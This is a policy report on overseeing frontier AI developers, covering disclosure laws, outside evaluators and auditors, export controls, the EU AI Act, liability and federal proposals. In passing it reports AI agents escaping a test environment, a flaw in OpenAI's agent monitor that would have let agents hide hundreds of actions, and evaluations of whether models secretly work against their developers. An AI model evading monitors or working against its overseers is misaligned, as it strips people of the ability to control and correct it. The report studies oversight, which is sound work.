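
Supporters of disclosure laws do not expect them to slow companies directly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues also see SB 53 as a first step that gives lawmakers evidence for later ones. California has begun to take those later steps. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on independent auditors in September and that the state proposed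 safety standards and continuing oversight of developers in November. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, the part that failed in July, so legislators will have to fix that themselves.

### Rivals, attackers and secrecy

Developers object, with reason, that detailed reports could help rivals catch up or show attackers what to try. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. A full account of how agents escaped from a test environment might also help someone build agents that do it on purpose.

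SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Khan criticizes a similar clause in OpenAI's proposal because the company would write the report and also decide what to leave out, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would require standard contents, a complete confidential copy for a regulator and someone to rule on disputed redactions. Under SB 53 the company must keep the complete version for five years, but it doesn't have to give the state a copy.

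Delaying publication can remove much of the risk that disclosure helps attackers. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. AI companies could similarly report an incident to the government at once and publish the details after fixing the weakness. Delay works less well for research methods, which stay valuable to rivals for longer. But a regulator can follow the pace of research without knowing the methods, since it mostly needs results, such as how capable a model is and how much computing power it took.

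Even results can be sensitive, because the race models suggest that companies may take more risks once they know how capable their rivals are. A regulator could avoid this by keeping each company's results secret and announcing only whether all the companies had kept to an agreed limit.

The regulator would then need staff who can judge the secret reports, because nobody else could check them. In California, this is the job of the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The office has started hiring, and Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works there. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

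## Independent evaluation and audit

Private evaluators, many of them nonprofits, do most of the outside checking of frontier developers. An evaluator may test a model, audit a company or supervise it. Testing means giving a model tasks and recording what it does. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, and can cover security, models that only staff use and how managers make safety decisions. A supervisor watches the work as it happens and, in regulated industries such as banking, can order changes.

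OpenAI's troubles in the summer show why the difference between evaluation and audit matters. On 26 June, according to its *Updates*, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This was after the first signs of trouble with OpenAI's agents in May and before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Pre-release tests of one model are a poor way to find a problem of this kind. An auditor might have asked who was responsible for following up the early signs, and a supervisor with access to the incident logs might have asked the same question in May.

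Companies can also audit themselves. Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that they could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and take reports from whistleblowers. The second layer of the White House accord, an internal team that checks the controls, is similar. Internal auditors can see almost everything without risking leaks to rivals, but they work for the company and depend on the board wanting to hear bad news. At Anthropic, a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

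### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside audits. It proposes that independent experts verify what developers claim about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The plan applies to companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, and covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

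Auditors would look at the whole company, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. They would need to interview staff and see training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. Gan's common rule would limit how companies divide their computing power, so an auditor with this access could check whether a company was obeying such a rule.

An audit can establish less the more the auditor has to rely on the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

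| Level | What the auditor examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Best existing practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
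| AAL-4 | The same range, deeply enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that the company cannot share even with them. The auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. This matters because reports in this field go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation on 15 July, and the company finished training at least one stronger model over the next two months.

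The plan has private auditors carry out the inspections under state oversight. A nonprofit body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, while the government would approve its standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The public would get a summary of each audit, while the audited company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full version. Governments could also create demand for audits by requiring them from companies that want public contracts.

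A government with few AI experts would find it easier to rely on independent auditors than to inspect the laboratories itself. It would still need to tell a good auditor from a lenient one, which takes some of the same expertise. The plan also depends on companies agreeing to audits until a law or a large customer requires them. Contributors to the plan include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier developers and would gain influence if it succeeded.

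### METR's access at Anthropic

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but at the time had no formal agreement or promise of access. Amodei's September essay went much further, offering to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their main findings "without editorial control".

The negotiations were harder than the essay suggested. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently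 softened. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by newer evaluators.

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

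| Anthropic's tier | Evaluator named in October | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has also been negotiating terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

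Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are good for checking whether Anthropic follows its own rules, since an evaluator rarely needs customer data or a model's architecture to do that. But Anthropic granted these terms voluntarily, and no law would stop it from ending them.

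### What METR found, and what Anthropic redacted

METR does not appear to have published anything under the October terms yet. Its two reports of 5 November, on the speed of Anthropic's research and on the August risk report, came from an earlier arrangement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, stressed that distinction in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). The earlier terms let Anthropic redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

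METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and could disclose that there were redactions. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR conceded the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence, so another expert might have read it differently.

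McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a strong reason to hide research methods from rivals, but a weaker one for hiding everything about what might slow progress down, because the public needs some of that information to judge how much time is left. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

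METR's other November report is the best evidence so far of what access can achieve. METR compared the public version of the August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public version could not have known this. Anthropic's redactions again kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

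In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods again in October but agreed that the risk was low. Outside review has therefore changed what Anthropic writes about its risks, but there is no public sign that it has changed the date of a training run.

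### OpenAI and the other signatories

OpenAI set much tighter terms when it first let evaluators inside. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, sent one researcher each to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI devices never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

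The same two groups investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

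On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
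| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that stay inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI chooses which employees the team can talk to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only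 if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Altman promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks they may satisfy the accord, but finds that they fall far short of that promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex raised that same issue, and nobody outside OpenAI could settle it. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also criticised the terms. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified,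 other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

None of the four assessments measures how fast OpenAI's research is advancing, so Anthropic could not use them to tell whether OpenAI had slowed down. OpenAI, by contrast, can at least read METR's estimate for Anthropic.

The other signatories have done less in public. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced anything like METR's access at Anthropic since they signed the accord. In February and March, before the accord, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

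### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The best evidence on what this does to an auditor's honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plant picked the auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

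- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

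The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show how much effect random assignment would have had without the repeat measurements or the new pay.

AI evaluators also face a conflict of interest, though METR has removed its most obvious form by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and it needs their permission for its next investigation, much as a Gujarat auditor needed the plant's next contract. METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that even evaluators the companies don't pay feel this pressure. Commercial auditors may have stronger ties to the companies. Accenture, which owns Faculty, set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

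Two of Gujarat's remedies, repeat checks and random assignment of auditors, would be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can expose a false chimney reading by measuring again, but honest evaluators can disagree about an AI company, as METR's own team did about how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Repeat checks would work better on plain facts, such as how many chips went to research or whether staff had reviewed an alarm. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can assess a frontier developer, though a small pool might be enough for the handful of developers involved.

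A modest levy on developers could pay for a central fund that supports several groups like METR, without letting any company choose its own evaluator. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on computing for training, research and internal use in just over two days.

The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so an honest report could cost the owner a lot of money. No American agency has comparable powers over a training run. Better rules for auditors would probably make reports on AI companies more truthful, but truthful reports might not change the companies' behaviour the way they changed the factories'.

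### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In the United States, these examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop a risky practice, fine it or remove its executives. National banks pay for their own supervision, but the regulator sets the fee and picks the examiners, which avoids the worst of the problem in Gujarat. METR's staff work inside Anthropic, but METR has none of these powers.

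It also has far fewer people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Krell argues that an evaluator with an employee's access also receives an employee's overwhelming volume of documents, and that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with them while trying to design its own tests.

Whether six METR staff are enough depends on what they have to check. In August, Anthropic's reviewers received about 50 high-priority alarms a week from the monitor that watches its agents. If METR's staff can see those cases, each of them would have to read eight or nine a week to check them all. They could also check whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build stronger ones. But they could not search the work of 30,000 agents for problems the monitor had missed.

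Larger teams also miss things. In 2012, one US regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when a group of traders lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its regular reports and that the examiners had been slow to ask for it. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat in which doubling inspections at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random, improved compliance only slightly. Inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst polluters. Six evaluators who can follow their suspicions may therefore find more than a larger team that has to stick to agreed questions, as Apollo's team must at OpenAI.

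Evaluators' lack of power is the more serious weakness. If METR found that an Anthropic training run was dangerous, it could tell the company's managers and then publish a warning, but the run could continue. Legal powers do not guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. Unlike METR, bank examiners cannot warn the public. American law keeps the results of their examinations secret, so depositors knew nothing about the findings.

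Anthropic could give its evaluators some power without waiting for Congress. For example, it could promise that the 14-day wait for a new model will end only when METR agrees that the company has finished its checks. METR might not want this role, because it would share the blame for a bad decision and might find it harder to criticise the decision afterwards. Anthropic could also withdraw the promise, as it withdrew its pledge to pause, unless a law made it binding.

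## Government powers to block, restrict or punish

A government can act against an AI company without the company's consent. It can cut off the company's chip supply, stop buying its models, fine it or take it to court. Lawmakers created most of these powers for other purposes, such as keeping military technology away from rivals, and none of them limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

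### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out a worldwide licensing system for chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

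A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, in one data centre or in several that work as one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, because an operator needs permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese customer on this scale. Some operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

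A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's law counts a model as frontier AI. OpenAI used more than 2,000 times as much computing power as 750 H100s provide at the end of 2025.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company as saying that Moonshot expects this six-month interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to around mid-2027. This is one unnamed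 person's account of an internal forecast, and BIS may still grant some licences.

Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, has also fallen behind schedule, but partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly helps developers refine models they have already trained, so blocking it delays updates. Rented chips matter more for pre-training, he says, so losing them should mainly delay the next generation.

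Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine. With a nine-month lead, American developers could work at 75% of today's pace for three years before Chinese developers caught up. With a four-month lead, they could do so for 16 months. But export controls don't limit how fast American developers work, and nothing obliges them to use the lead for safety.

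The controls may also become less effective the more Washington uses them. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build training systems around Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but he also expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

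The rule also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought its existing authority did not cover it. The House has passed such a bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

Congress is also close to adding three other measures to this year's defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. A year ago, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

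Export law can also restrict American developers. In June 2026, officials used it to force a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. Customers lost access during the shutdown, but Anthropic did not have to stop training.

### The Department of War against Anthropic

A government can also use its position as a customer against an AI company, as the US Department of War (the Pentagon) did with Anthropic. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later demanded it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

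On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. His department relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation under the first law "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She also found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, a mistake the company could easily have corrected.

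A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

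In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

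The dispute had little visible effect on the pace of research. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day of its revenue in the third quarter. The designation that Judge Lin struck down was a greater danger to Anthropic's business because it required military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. The government was pressing Anthropic to remove limits on what Claude could do. A large customer could instead use the same pressure to demand better safeguards, but only from companies that want its business.

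### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most direct powers over frontier models. Since August 2025, every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to document how it built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

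The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. Companies plan their training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. California's law does not require this kind of notice.

If an evaluation points to a serious risk, the EU AI Office can order the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days of sales. A developer might still choose to pay this substantial fine if it expects a few months' lead to win it a large market, though an order to withdraw the model would cost it far more.

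In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also gave companies until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. These delays mainly affect the pace of adoption. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

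The AI Office gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago, and no fines are publicly known. Enforcement could provoke US retaliation, because Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies.

Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT gives some idea of what a withdrawal would do. That March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with an age check and clearer privacy information. Nothing suggests that the order slowed OpenAI's research. The AI Act is similarly limited because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

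### Liability and the attorneys general

Courts can penalise AI companies even where no regulator has the staff to supervise them. Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by an AI system can claim damages by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Companies that expect to pay such damages have a reason to prevent accidents.

Lawsuits have already changed how companies behave. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had collected for training. It had announced $13 billion in new investment the same week, so the settlement is unlikely to have slowed it much.

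Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can pay at most that amount, so its expected liability is $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to ignore nine tenths of the expected harm.

Even perfect liability would not end the race. In Gan's main scenario, making each company factor all the danger it creates into its decisions would close about 61% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for the rest of the gap.

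The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. Companies would then pay for near misses while they still had the money. However, courts would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and even specialists disagree widely about such probabilities.

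State attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. They supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. They let the plan go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors.
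- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The head of that committee cannot sit on the company's board.

The third condition creates a legally backed power to halt a model, which is rare in the industry. But the people who hold it belong to OpenAI's own foundation, and they are not publicly known to have used it. Their power covers only releases, so it would not have prevented last summer's attack. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may go further, since a court order could change how the company runs its internal tests. No other leading developer began as a charity, so attorneys general cannot impose the same conditions elsewhere.

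### Two proposals for federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to require testing of frontier models but disagree about what should happen when a model fails. OpenAI published its proposal in June 2026. Amodei published his the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a stricter version followed in November.

| | OpenAI, June | Amodei, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
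| Compulsory testing | By the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By a government agency or approved private testers | Government-approved testing, with evaluators inside the company |
| Government can block release | No | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Yes |
| Limits on training or internal use | None, but outsiders would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement | None | Risk assessments, safety standards and a waiting period |

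Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings with its response. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded centre would therefore lose its only chance to examine a model before the public got it. OpenAI does propose increasing the centre's funding first, and a deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing.

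Amodei compares AI regulation to aircraft regulation, under which manufacturers cannot sell a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. In June he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release because of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Five months later he extended the idea to training. Under his proposal, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, companies could train or deploy more capable systems only if they met matching safety standards.

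His most specific limit on speed is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a stronger one, which a qualified agency could extend. He calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Suppose again that the first generation of models takes six months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. Ten generations would take about 27 months. If a 75-day wait followed each generation and the company could do nothing useful during it, the ten would take about 51 months, and no generation could take less than 75 days.

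That floor is still low. Generations could eventually come more than twice as fast as the six-month pace in this example, and sooner if researchers kept working with the previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

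Tests also have to give clear answers before officials can act on them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one by one will fail. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the principles but suspects a company could game the required risk reports without much difficulty. Amodei would leave negligence law in place, so a company that passed every test could still be liable for harm.

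Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for such a law. He says its lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says his five principles will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Anthropic could prove Bullock wrong by backing a bill that contains them in the new Congress.

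### Regulating companies, approving training runs

Most of these proposals need a test for which models they cover, usually the amount of computation used in training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is the wrong test. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches ordinary models. It can miss dangerous systems because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

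One proposal would regulate AI companies as a whole rather than their individual products. The law would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, about five to ten firms in the United States. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole because its products change too quickly to approve one at a time.

Regulating companies suits the pace of research better than regulating individual models. Rules for companies could cover unreleased models, the security of research secrets and the risk of an employee sabotaging safety systems. They would also cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells nothing, which California's revenue threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and a law could require anything from yearly reports to a limit on research.

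*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could enforce a limit on training. Companies would first notify officials of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission to begin, as rocket companies already do before a launch. Data centres would report how customers used their chips. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Officials could prevent any company that refused to take part from obtaining large numbers of advanced chips.

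Such a system could enforce Gan's common rule, because chips are easier to count than dangerous abilities. Belfield assumes progress will continue to depend on huge training runs. If developers reached the same abilities with far fewer chips, or spread training across many small sites, officials would miss some of the work.

### Nationalisation

A government could also take over development. Belfield's version is a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at a few secure sites. Under full nationalisation, the state would own the companies or their frontier laboratories.

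Either would end the competition between American developers, one of the reasons they race in Gan's model. Officials could then slow a single project without worrying that a rival company would overtake it.

But a state-owned project would still face foreign rivals, and governments do not always stop a weapons programme when the original reason for it disappears. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close, yet the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left.

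American law makes a sudden takeover difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. At a value of $1 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost about a fifth of the federal government's yearly revenue. The government would also need to keep the researchers, who could resign. A partnership would be cheaper but would leave the companies with much of their influence.

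### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example to keep out rivals. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

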